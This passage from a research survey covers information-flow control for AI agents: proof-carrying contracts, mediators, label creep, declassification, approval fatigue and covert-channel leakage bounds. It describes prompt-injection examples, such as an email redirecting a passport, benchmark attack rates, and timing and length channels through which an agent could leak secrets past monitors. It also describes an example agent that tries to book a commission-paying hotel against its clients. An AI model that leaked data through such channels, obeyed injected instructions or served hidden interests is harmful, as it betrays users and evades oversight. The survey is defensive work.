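The definitions and proofs are about 20,000 lines long, partly because the proofs compare two runs. A method call in Java can end in five ways, such as returning normally or failing with an error that the caller handles. Two runs of the same call can end in 15 combinations, and each one needed its own proof. Coq can also turn the finished proof into a working checker, which leaves less room for mistakes in going from the mathematics to the software.

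Barthe and colleagues assumed that the checker for errors was correct and left that proof for later. Their theorem doesn't consider runs that never finish, and their Java subset has no threads or declassification. The lack of declassification was a practical problem even for testing, because most of the existing programs they wanted to try use it heavily.

Still, this is much closer to what a payroll tool needs than a proof of memory safety is. It also shows why type checking amounts to a light form of proof. The hard reasoning is done once, for the type system, and each new program then needs only an automatic check.

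### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The term "proof-carrying code" has broadened since the 1990s. Komendantskaya (2025) notes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that it now covers languages in which people write both programs and proofs, such as Coq (now called Rocq) and Agda. Recent proposals for agents instead attach proofs to actions.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a system in which an agent must supply a proof with every tool call. The parties first agree on a formal contract. The agent then works inside a controlled environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

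Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to a particular consulate. The agent first tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the call fails. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and that call fails too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection, because in both cases the statement the agent would have to prove is false.

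To state the obligation, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting from state s, may lead to state s′. The relation D is a model of the tool that somebody has to supply. The agent must prove, for every active state s that satisfies the contract and matches what the agent can see, that

(D(i, s, s′) for at least one s′) ∧ (for all s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

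The second part means that no possible outcome, including an intermediate one, breaks the contract. The first part excludes calls that the model doesn't cover, because the second part would be trivially true for them. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to make a booking that could cost up to 1,200 with fees. The total could reach 2,100 euros, which would break the contract, so no proof exists.

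Prices and other facts may change while the agent writes its proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that could happen during a stated number of the Airlock's control steps. If the agent takes longer than that, the proof expires.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved in Lean that, under their assumptions, the contract holds throughout execution for any agent, including a malicious one. They did not test how often agents can find the proofs or complete useful work. They say a future evaluation should count completed tasks as well as violations, because otherwise a system that rejected every call would score perfectly.

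The passport rule protects confidential data through a proof about actions, which covers the states that one call may reach and doesn't compare two runs. The rule works because the Airlock hides the passport's contents from the agent and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient. An average salary is harder to protect this way because it is a new number rather than a copy of the file. A contract could forbid publishing the average only if the recorded state showed that it came from the payroll, so the tool models would have to track where it came from.

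The paper also formally describes how the Airlock isolates the agent, citing early work on noninterference. This description supports the claim that the guarantees hold whatever the agent does. But if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees, even when every tool call has a valid proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues discuss several related proposals from 2026. *Alignment Contracts* comes closest to addressing confidentiality. It has a language for specifying permitted disclosures and a machine-checked theorem that the events its monitor records obey the contract. The theorem doesn't cover disclosures the language can't describe, or what permitted messages mean. *Type-Checked Compliance* would translate financial policies into Lean and check actions against them. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, the "proof" is a record of evidence such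 as approval receipts, which can help people hold an agent to account but isn't a mathematical proof.

### Cryptographic certificates for actions

Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (June 2026) proposed that an agent attach a short cryptographic certificate to an action to show that the action meets a formal policy. The recipient could check the certificate without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations.

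The method first turns the policy into arithmetic. Each condition becomes an expression that equals zero if the condition is true and is positive if it is false. An equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, suppose a policy allows payments only to supplier 17 or supplier 42, and only in currency 1. A payment to supplier p in currency c is valid if

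(p − 17)² · (p − 42)² + (c − 1)² = 0

The expression equals zero for a payment to supplier 42 in currency 1. For a payment to supplier 50 in the same currency, it equals 33² · 8² = 69,696, so that payment breaks the policy. Existing cryptographic methods can then produce a certificate that the expression equals zero.

The method can also cover calculations with several steps, but the certificate's data must include the steps as well as the answer. For a certificate that 2² = 4 under Gabbay's definition of powers, the data must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with a link from each result to the one it depends on.

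These certificates, too, are about actions. Gabbay's worked examples are arithmetic and don't deal with information flow. He suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check a statement without seeing the private data behind it. They hide data from whoever checks the certificate, but they don't limit where the action sends data. For example, an agent could attach a valid certificate to a payment whose amount reveals somebody's salary.

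Gabbay presents the mathematics and leaves open how to build a full system. He also points out that a certificate can't show that the policy was the right one.

Neither his certificates nor Proof-Carrying Contracts attaches a proof of noninterference to a tool that an agent has written and saved. The designs in earlier sections do not either. L3M's theorems are about its own runtime, and LLMbda's noninterference theorem relies on run-time labels. The type checks in TACIT and ELBA are the nearest equivalent to the Java verifier.

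### The objection from regenerated code

Agents often revise their tools, and a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) raises this problem for device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control its hardware. The paper considers a possibly hostile model that writes a new driver for each machine.

In their view, a proof makes such a driver safe only if the model supplies a valid proof for every new version, the proof's description of the hardware is complete and correct, the software that turns the proved program into running code is trustworthy, and the code that runs is the code that the proof covers. If any of these conditions fails, the user gets no warning, and the driver may do something irreversible.

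Confidentiality can fail silently in this way in Java. Both Jif and the bytecode verifier rely on the assumption that a reference to an object reveals only what the object contains. Barthe and colleagues report that Daniel Hedin and David Sands found this to be false for most implementations of Java's standard library. Hedin and Sands wrote a program that passes Jif's type check but still leaks information through library calls.

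Hu and colleagues propose that the driver only suggest commands, and that a small trusted program called a mediator decide whether to carry them out. Suppose the operating system requests a write to disk blocks 100 to 107, but the driver suggests a write starting at block 200. A monitor that checks only whether block 200 exists would allow this. The mediator has the original request, so it compares the block numbers and rejects the command. The mediator doesn't change when the driver does, so a new driver needs no new proof.

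This works best when the command contains everything needed to judge it. Hu and colleagues explicitly require that the mediator be able to observe every input the specification depends on. A request to publish the number 50,000 doesn't meet this requirement, because the number alone doesn't show whether it came from the payroll or the survey. Systems such as FIDES and Agent libOS can check confidentiality at this point only because they have tracked labels through the earlier steps.

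### Cheaper proofs and their assumptions

One reply to Hu and colleagues is that new proofs may no longer take much effort. For confidentiality, a type checker already removes most of the work, since a revised tool needs only another automatic check. For properties that need a full proof, Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the effort historically needed to write proofs by hand, while checking them remains easy. They mention a language model that helped develop a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. Hu and colleagues themselves cite work in which models generated distributed protocols together with machine-checked proofs.

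These examples show that models can write serious proofs about software, including software they generate. But neither paper gives success rates, and one large proof is weak evidence that an agent could reliably prove its own tools safe during a task. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest libraries of reusable results about common tools, so that most proofs reduce to simple arithmetic or checking a few cases. They acknowledge that some proofs will be too hard to find in time.

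Proof-Carrying Contracts also avoids part of the objection. Each proof is about a single call, so it doesn't depend on which version of the agent or its code produced that call. The Airlock checks the proof just before the action, which is when Hu and colleagues want the decision made.

Reducing the work that proofs require doesn't correct wrong assumptions. If the model of a payment tool left out a fee, the Airlock could accept a correct proof and the agent could still exceed its budget. A mediator has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues say that it would enforce a specification even if it was faulty, and its guarantee also requires that no action can bypass it. Their argument is therefore stronger on the work of repeated proofs than on silent failure, although checking the actual command does avoid some assumptions about how the code was compiled and loaded.

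Hu and colleagues concede that a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator. They don't claim that a mediator leaves less code to trust. They think proofs would still be useful with a mediator, because a verified driver would make fewer suggestions that the mediator has to reject. Their position paper has no implementation or measurements, so it can't show whether mediation would take less work than proving each new version.

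## Label creep and the controlled release of data

Label tracking lets a system judge a request to publish the number 50,000, but it also causes label creep. Once an agent has read a secret, reading harmless data does not return its label to "public", so the runtime may refuse ordinary actions for the rest of the task.

### How one secret blocks later work

Suppose a manager asks an agent to tell her the average salary, publish the results of a customer survey, and email a caterer the date of the staff party, and that the runtime keeps a single label for the whole conversation.

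1. The conversation starts at L (public).
2. The agent reads payroll.csv, and the label becomes L ⊔ H = H (secret).
3. The agent tells the manager the average. She may see salaries, so the runtime allows it.
4. The agent reads the survey file. The label stays at H ⊔ L = H.
5. The agent asks to publish the survey average. The website is public and H ⋢ L, so the runtime refuses.
6. The agent asks to email the caterer, and the runtime refuses for the same reason.

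Neither of the last two messages contains anything from the payroll. If the agent had done the three jobs in reverse order, all of them would have succeeded. More precise labels would help, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open problem how to choose which parts of a model's context to label separately. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES and CaMeL do, helps only if the planner can choose its next step without reading that data.

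A growing tool library can make label creep worse, because saved tools can bring restrictions into new conversations that would otherwise start at L. If a tool's code carries a secret label, as it can under LLMbda's rule, a task that uses the tool, or uses a later tool built on it, becomes restricted even if it never reads the payroll. Tools with undeclared inputs can have the same effect.

### How far the layout of agents can help

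A company can divide work among several agents so that a secret affects only the agents that handle it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation without language models to see how much this helps. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each a graph of 20 tool calls in which some calls depended on the results of others. They spread the calls across five agents and marked some of them as sensitive. An agent's label rose to secret when it made a sensitive call, received secret data or merely relayed such data, and it never fell again. The measure of lost usefulness was

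loss = (calls that introduce a secret or run under a secret label) / (all calls)

Gregory and colleagues compared each layout with an ideal one for the task, which directly linked only the agents that needed to exchange data. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the loss was higher than in the ideal layout by about 5 percentage points in a star, where a central agent relays messages, 4 points in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. A mesh, which links every agent to every other, did as well as the ideal.

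The difference arises because the central agent in a star network picks up a secret label when it relays a secret, and it can then spread that label to agents that never needed the secret. Across nine layouts, networks with higher density (the share of possible links that exist) tended to lose less, with a rank correlation between density and loss as strong as −0.96.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, but it created more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, while a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout, which supports L3M's separation of private data from other work.

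Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone can't prevent the loss. Their measure makes this conclusion almost inevitable, because it counts the four sensitive calls as a 20% loss, while layout changes the total by only 3 to 5 points. It also counts every call under a secret label as lost, although many such calls send nothing out and a real system would allow them. The simulated agents couldn't hide data in variables, and the tasks were random. The results are therefore better evidence for which layouts spread labels than for how many tasks a real company would lose.

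### Labels from influential inputs only

An agent that has read both the payroll and the survey may need only the survey to write a web page. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, whose paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, use this fact to give answers less restrictive labels. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer y using all the documents C.
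2. For a less restrictive label ℓ′, the system keeps only C_ℓ′, the documents with labels at or below ℓ′. It then measures how well the model could have predicted y from those documents alone.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good, the system accepts ℓ′ as a candidate and tries labels that are less restrictive still.
4. The model writes a new answer using only the documents that the chosen label allows. The system returns this answer with that label and discards y.

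The test in the third step is

U(y | C) − U(y | C_ℓ′) ≤ λ

where U measures how well the model predicts y and λ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate.

The fourth step protects the data even if the system wrongly decides that the payroll had no influence, because the model writes the new answer without seeing the payroll, though that answer may be worse. The choice of label still depends on the first answer, so an observer who sees whether the page appears might learn a little about the secret documents.

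Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models. In a synthetic test with 14 documents per question and about 16,000 possible combinations, it found exactly the right labels 86% of the time. Asking the larger model which documents it had used found them only 13% of the time. In a set of news articles, 647 of 3,465 questions allowed a less restrictive label, and the method found it for 39% to 57% of these, depending on the model. In 40 short agent conversations, it improved the label in 17 or 19 of the 20 cases where this was possible.

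The models are old, and both the news and agent tests used labels for trustworthiness rather than secrecy. The method also assumes that the documents' own labels are correct. It needs only a few extra model calls when there are two labels, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from improving a label.

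The search is unnecessary when the destination is known in advance. If the output will appear on a public web page, for example, the system can retrieve only public documents. Siddiqui and colleagues consider their method more useful for text whose later use is uncertain, such as an email that somebody may forward.

### Planning around the labels

An agent could also avoid some refusals by choosing its steps more carefully, but most planners aren't given the policies that the runtime enforces. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the policy for each tool and the current label of the planner's context. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

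Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an important action. The user can endorse the email once before the planner reads it, instead of having to approve ten separate calls.

The paper measures autonomy in two ways. The first, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task, so TCR@0 is the share completed without any approvals. The second is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

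| Planner | Tasks completed without approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of web browsing under attack, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack. Users in WASP only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to open untrusted text.

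These figures show that some interruptions can be avoided without weakening the policy. No real users took part, so the figures rest on the assumption that a person would approve every questionable call in a successful run and stop the harmful ones. Endorsement also makes security depend heavily on one decision, because a user who endorses an email with a hidden instruction removes the later checks on it.

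Prudentia doesn't offer a matching way to relabel secrets as public. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so its designers prefer to have each call approved. In the manager's example, an agent that knew the policies could publish the survey and email the caterer before opening the payroll, but planning alone would not make the payroll average public.

### Recovery instead of refusal in APPA

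*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict rule for combining labels but gives the agent ways to continue after a refusal. It labels a conversation with its permitted readers and its level of trust, and before each call it works out what the label would be afterwards. For example, a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it to an outside lawyer in a single call. A check of the current label would allow this, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's label first, so it refuses the call before the tool runs. It also checks the actual result before the model sees it, in case the tool returns something its description didn't declare.

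Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading can never repair a forbidden release, since it can only remove readers or lower trust. When APPA refuses a call, it therefore searches for other routes that the operator has allowed:

- **An earlier step.** The policy may require the agent to log a legal clearance before it sends a contract.
- **A ruling on this call.** A fixed rule, a person or another model approves the exact call. The ruling doesn't change any label or carry over to another call, much like a one-time release in Agent libOS.
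- **A transformation.** An approved program removes the sensitive parts, such as personal details in a staff record.
- **A separate branch.** If a call would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the agent can make that call in a temporary copy of the conversation.

The branch starts with the original conversation's label, so the agent can't use a branch to remove a label it already has. In the manager's example, the agent could read the payroll in a branch and tell her the average from there. The main conversation would stay labeled public, so the agent could still publish the survey and email the caterer.

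A branch can also return an answer in a fixed form, such as a number in a set range or a choice from a list. This limits how much information comes back, but a hostile instruction could still make the branch return a false value. A fixed form also doesn't make the answer public. If the branch returned the payroll average, the main conversation would have to carry the payroll's label unless the operator had approved a weaker one for that answer.

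When a tool has no label, as would be the case for average_column, APPA marks its results "unknown" and lets the agent keep working with them. When a check needs the label, APPA calls a trusted function known as a cast to determine it. The operator limits how permissive that label can be, and APPA refuses the release if no cast applies.

This gradual labelling is as safe as complete labelling only if each cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. For average_column, somebody would still need to provide a cast that distinguishes a payroll average from a survey average, although the company can postpone that work until the result is about to leave.

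### How well recovery worked

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote 20 office scenarios, called Bench-Corp, in which early steps can block later ones. In one, an agent must check a confidential staff record and then send a routine update to the whole company. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged over ordinary prompts and prompts that encouraged the agent to follow planted instructions.

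| Set-up | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 90.5% | 33% |
| APPA | 88.0% | 0% |
| APPA without branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| APPA without recovery plans | 35.0% | 0% |

Recovery accounts for most of APPA's usefulness in these scenarios, since the versions without it were equally secure but completed far fewer tasks. Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the tasks across three models, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. These results are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the policies the researchers gave it lacked several rules that the scenarios tested, such as exact recipients and required earlier steps.

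APPA reduced task completion more on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks that other researchers wrote. It completed 64% to 77% of the tasks with no successful attacks, while an unguarded agent completed 83% to 98% but attacks succeeded in 12% to 67% of runs. Some of APPA's failures were correct answers that lacked the exact phrase the scoring program expected.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, but these runs repeat only 44 tasks, so they are not independent tests. The guarantee also depends on correct tool descriptions, casts and transformations. Neither benchmark tests the reuse of tools that agents write themselves.

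Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks usually end once the agent reaches a single goal, so a restrictive label has little later work to block. Tests on AgentDojo, including Prudentia's, may therefore understate label creep.

### What, who, where and when

Planning and branches can keep the payroll from blocking other work, but the company may want to publish the payroll average. It then needs a declassification rule. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort such rules by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

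The average salary is one of their own examples. A rule about what to release can state that the public may learn the average and nothing more. Write avg(d) for the average salary in data d. A program P obeys the rule if, for all d₁ and d₂,

d₁ ≈ d₂ ∧ avg(d₁) = avg(d₂) ⟹ P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂)

This is noninterference with one exception. Salaries of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 have the same average as salaries of 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000, so a program that follows the rule must publish the same page for both. It may publish the average of 50,000 but not the highest salary, because that is 60,000 in one case and 70,000 in the other.

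A rule that allows the release of an average salary works well for a thousand employees but doesn't protect a lone employee, whose salary is the average. A sensible policy would therefore consider the number of people as well as the formula.

Who controls the release matters because a harmless rule can become harmful if an outsider chooses the inputs. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits asks for different ones each time and collects the whole number. Similarly, somebody who can choose which rows average_column receives could submit one employee's row at a time and learn each employee's value.

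Robust declassification addresses this by requiring that an attacker who can influence the system learn no more than one who only watches. Costa and colleagues describe a version for agents that allows a release if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. This protects against injected instructions, but it treats every release from a trusted context as intentional. If Thursday's planner chose payroll.csv by mistake after reading only trusted text, the rule would allow the release of the average.

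A rule about where data may be released can limit releases to one reviewed part of the system. An agent could then write any number of tools, but none could lower a label. A rule about when data may be released can make a release wait for an event, such as a payment or a manager's approval.

Timing also matters for repeated releases. Suppose a company of 1,000 people publishes an average salary of 50,000 in May. One person leaves, nobody else's salary changes, and the company publishes an average of 49,900 in June. Each average would be acceptable to publish on its own, but together they show that total salaries fell from 50,000,000 to 49,850,100, so the person who left earned 149,900.

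### Letting a language model decide

Fixed rules work poorly on free text, so some systems ask a language model whether a release is acceptable. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled token influenced an output, but influence doesn't show that a disclosure is wrong, since a user's request may require private information. A language model therefore makes the final decision. The content checker in Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal has a similar role when the recipient is unknown.

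Other designers give models less authority. *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, lets a model point to evidence for a release but not authorise it alone. In Agent libOS, Zhang lets a model block a release or send it to a person, but never approve it. This is safer if an attacker can mislead the model, because a wrong answer can stop legitimate work but can't release a secret. However, people have to make more of the decisions.

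### Approval fatigue

People are bad at making these decisions repeatedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

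Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that checks commands in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. The study also tested dangerous commands in general, so it doesn't measure how well people spot data leaks. Anthropic used the results to support making its classifier the default. Still, low stakes can't easily explain why people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, and the drop is consistent with approval fatigue.

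People also avoid approval requests by writing rules that approve some commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such rules. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which would include every Python tool that an agent writes for itself.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject some plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they have a safety concern, but the difference is a reason to ask people fewer and more meaningful questions. Prudentia does this by asking users to endorse a to-do list once, although nobody has shown that they would examine the list carefully.

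A manager who is asked only "Publish 50,000?" can't tell where the number came from or how many salaries it covers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* suggests that requests for approval should show where the data came from and what labels it carries. It leaves the design of such requests to future work and warns that attackers may try to manipulate what people see.

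## Leaks the guarantees do not cover

An agent can reveal a secret without putting it in any message, for example through how long it takes to answer or whether it answers at all. A manager who approves the release of an average salary can see the figure beforehand, but may not see these leaks. Most published defences leave at least some of these routes open. Their guarantees also depend on labels, software and people, any of which may fail.

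### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. He pointed out that wrong results leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The same is true of tools that agents write themselves. A company will probably notice that average_column calculates the wrong average long before it notices that the tool leaks.

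Lampson described three ways a program can leak data. It can store the data where another program will later read it, such as in a temporary file. It can hide the data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which has to reach the program's owner. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. Finally, a program can use a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's load. Stephen Chong of Harvard University uses the term "side channel" for a covert channel that an outsider exploits just by watching.

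Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise collect data and pass it on later. The code of average_column follows this rule, but an agent with a tool library breaks it by design. Lampson also required that a confined program call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined. To close the remaining channels, the caller would have to determine everything the program feeds into them, and the operating system would have to enforce this, perhaps by slowing the program down. Lampson expected enforcement to require substantial resources. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information the channels can carry.

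### Leaks through what an agent does

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists four channels that remain even when an agent can send only approved kinds of message. The time between an agent's requests and the length of its messages can both depend on a secret. Information can also leak through whether the agent makes a particular call, and through its choice among several accurate summaries, phrasings or orderings of the same facts.

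*Operationalizing CaMeL* cites attacks on cryptographic software in which timing differences of less than a millisecond revealed secret keys. An agent's timing is much noisier because network and model delays vary. However, Lampson noted that suitable coding can send information through a noisy channel reliably, though more slowly.

TACIT's type checks don't cover timing either. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that code working on a wrapped secret could still leak a bit through its running time. Costa and colleagues also exclude the length of network packets from the FIDES guarantee.

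An error that depends on a secret can reveal one bit per run, and storage limits can leak information in a similar way. The proofs in *PerMIT* assume that the agent's memory is unlimited, but real memory has quotas. A message that the store is full would reveal something to the planner about how much hidden data the store holds. *PerMIT* therefore requires deployments to ensure that the total amount stored never affects how an operation behaves.

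### Runs that never finish

Type checks such as Volpano and colleagues' guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference, a weaker property that ignores runs that don't finish:

d₁ ≈ d₂ ∧ P finishes on both d₁ and d₂ ⟹ P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂)

The stricter property also requires that if P finishes on one of two such inputs, it finishes on the other. Suppose a payroll tool loops forever if anyone earns more than 150,000 and otherwise publishes the word "Done". The weaker property allows this tool because every run that finishes publishes the same word. The stricter one forbids it because a reader who never sees "Done" learns something about the salaries.

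*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) showed that programs that satisfy the weaker property can leak a whole secret if they publish results as they run, because the point at which the output stops can reveal it. Type checkers such as Jif's accept such programs. Researchers had often said that the weaker property lets through at most one bit per run, which is true if an observer sees only the final result.

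Askarov and colleagues gave a definition that fits such programs. Let K(o₁, …, oₙ) be the set of secrets that an observer still considers possible after seeing n outputs. The program satisfies the definition if, for every sequence of outputs it can produce,

K(o₁, …, oₙ) = {secrets for which the program produces at least n outputs}

So the observer may learn from the fact that another output appeared, but not from what it said.

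They also proved that a program obeying this rule can leak a secret no faster than by searching through the possible values. If the secret is long and uniformly random, an observer who watches for any feasible time learns almost nothing. This is reassuring for a 256-bit cryptographic key, but it offers little protection for salaries, which are neither long nor random. There are only about 200,000 whole-number salaries up to 200,000, so a program can search through them quickly.

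A crash, such as when a program runs out of memory, can leak information in the same way as an endless loop, so banning endless loops would not be enough to prevent such leaks.

The stricter property is hard to enforce. One approach forbids any loop whose condition depends on a secret. This rule would reject average_column, because it loops over the payroll's rows and the number of rows is also secret. It would do so even though the loop always ends. The alternative is to prove that each such loop ends, which is difficult in general.

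Language models add a further complication because their answers are random. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of public results rather than the results themselves. The strict property requires these probabilities to be the same whatever the secret is, including the probability of no result. The weaker property, which they prove for LLMbda, allows a difference that depends on how often runs fail to finish. If μ and ν are the probabilities of the public results under two different secrets, then

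Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here div is the probability that a run doesn't finish, and Δ is half the sum of the differences in each result's probability between one secret and another. If runs fail to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 10% with another, Δ is at most 0.06. If every run finishes, Δ is zero and the strict property holds. A run that LLMbda stops for breaking a rule counts as unfinished, so the bound is weaker for an agent whose actions LLMbda often blocks.

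### Measuring leakage in bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The usual measure of a leak is the mutual information between a secret X and an output Y,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is an observer's average uncertainty about the output beforehand, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer already knew the secret.

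Suppose a tool publishes whether one employee earns at least 100,000. If half the staff do, the answer carries one bit. If only one person in ten does, it carries 0.47 bits on average, because the answer is usually "no", which reveals little. But a "yes" reveals much more, about 3.3 bits. So the average can be low even when the tool leaks a lot about a few people. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, since a single bit can reveal whether Ben has a disciplinary file.

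*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this measure to an agent's choice of action. A filter sits between the model and outside services. It passes on only outputs from a fixed set D and turns everything else into a refusal, so each call has at most |D| + 1 possible results and carries at most

log₂(|D| + 1) bits

The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. With 15 permitted outputs, each call can carry up to 4 bits, so 64 calls can carry up to 256. The bound assumes that the outputs are fixed. If a permitted call includes free text, the text can carry far more.

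The same arithmetic applies to the yes-or-no answers that a FIDES policy may let through. Eighteen such answers can distinguish 262,144 possible salaries. Garby and colleagues also object that a single run cannot show whether such an answer was a release the designer intended or a leak. FIDES's own tests did not use the option to let these answers through.

### The leakage bound in L3M

Eisenach and colleagues derive a bound for their arrangement in which a private agent can read a company's source code and a separate researcher agent can use the web. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent writes to the researcher, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information. If M always has a fixed width of k bytes, then

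I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The first inequality holds because the researcher gets information about the source code only through M, and processing M can't add any. The second holds because a message can't reveal more information than it contains. The last holds because a byte has eight bits. The bound doesn't depend on how many websites the researcher contacts.

With k = 64, at most 512 bits can leak. That is a strict limit for a large body of source code, but 512 bits can hold two 256-bit keys, so the limit doesn't protect a company that has to keep a key secret. The company can't easily choose a much smaller k, either, because the paper's example question, "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", already takes 49 bytes. Since M includes every message, ten questions of 64 bytes each would raise the limit to 5,120 bits.

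The bound holds only if the width is fixed and every other route between the two agents, including the timing and number of messages and any shared files, either counts towards M or is impossible. If the width varies, the length of the message is itself a channel. L3M's permissions separate the agents but don't establish these conditions, and L3M doesn't enforce a limit on the information that passes.

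Eisenach and colleagues also sketch an extension in which the runtime would count, for each kind of confidential data, the bytes an agent has read and the bytes it has sent out since. The leak could be no larger than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that has read 64 confidential bytes and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each can have leaked at most 64 bytes.

The meter has to count what agents read because, once a model has processed payroll data, nobody can tell which bytes of its output came from that data. The disadvantage is that an agent uses up a large allowance when it reads a large payroll file to calculate one average.

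In this design, a stored file would carry its own limit, tied to a hash of its contents. This could cover a tool like pay_check, whose code contains the highest salary. If somebody changed the file, the hash would no longer match, and the runtime would treat the whole file as confidential. The current version of L3M implements none of this.

### Countermeasures and their costs

*AgenticOS* has a countermeasure for each of its channels. It collects outgoing requests and sends them in fixed time windows, and it pads messages to fixed block sizes. In sensitive settings, it makes agents fill in templates or choose from lists instead of writing freely. It also limits the rate and total number of requests.

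These measures slow the agent down or make it send more data. With ten-second windows, a request waits five seconds on average, which adds about four minutes to a task with 50 requests in a row. Padding a 100-byte answer to 4,096 bytes makes it about 40 times as large. Templates save time and data, but they rule out tasks that need free text.

*AgenticOS* aims to reduce covert channels to a low rate that people can monitor, not to eliminate them. Whether a low rate is good enough depends on the secret and on how long the channel stays open. At one bit per minute, a channel carries 1,440 bits a day, enough for five 256-bit keys. A tool that remains in a library for months could keep such a channel open that long.

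For errors, *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends that tools return an ordinary value marked as a success or a failure, and that both cases take the same time and follow the same steps. Each run then takes as long as the slower case. L3M's design is similar for an agent that asks a separate model about an untrusted web page. The only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear", and a crash or a timeout also becomes "unclear".

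To limit timing leaks, *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests removing precise clocks from untrusted code or adding random delays, and processing tool calls in a fixed order and at a fixed pace. *PerMIT* gives its planner no clock and hides from it the output of any tool that reports the time. This prevents the planner from acting on timing, but an outsider can still measure how long the agent takes, and *PerMIT* leaves that leak out of scope.

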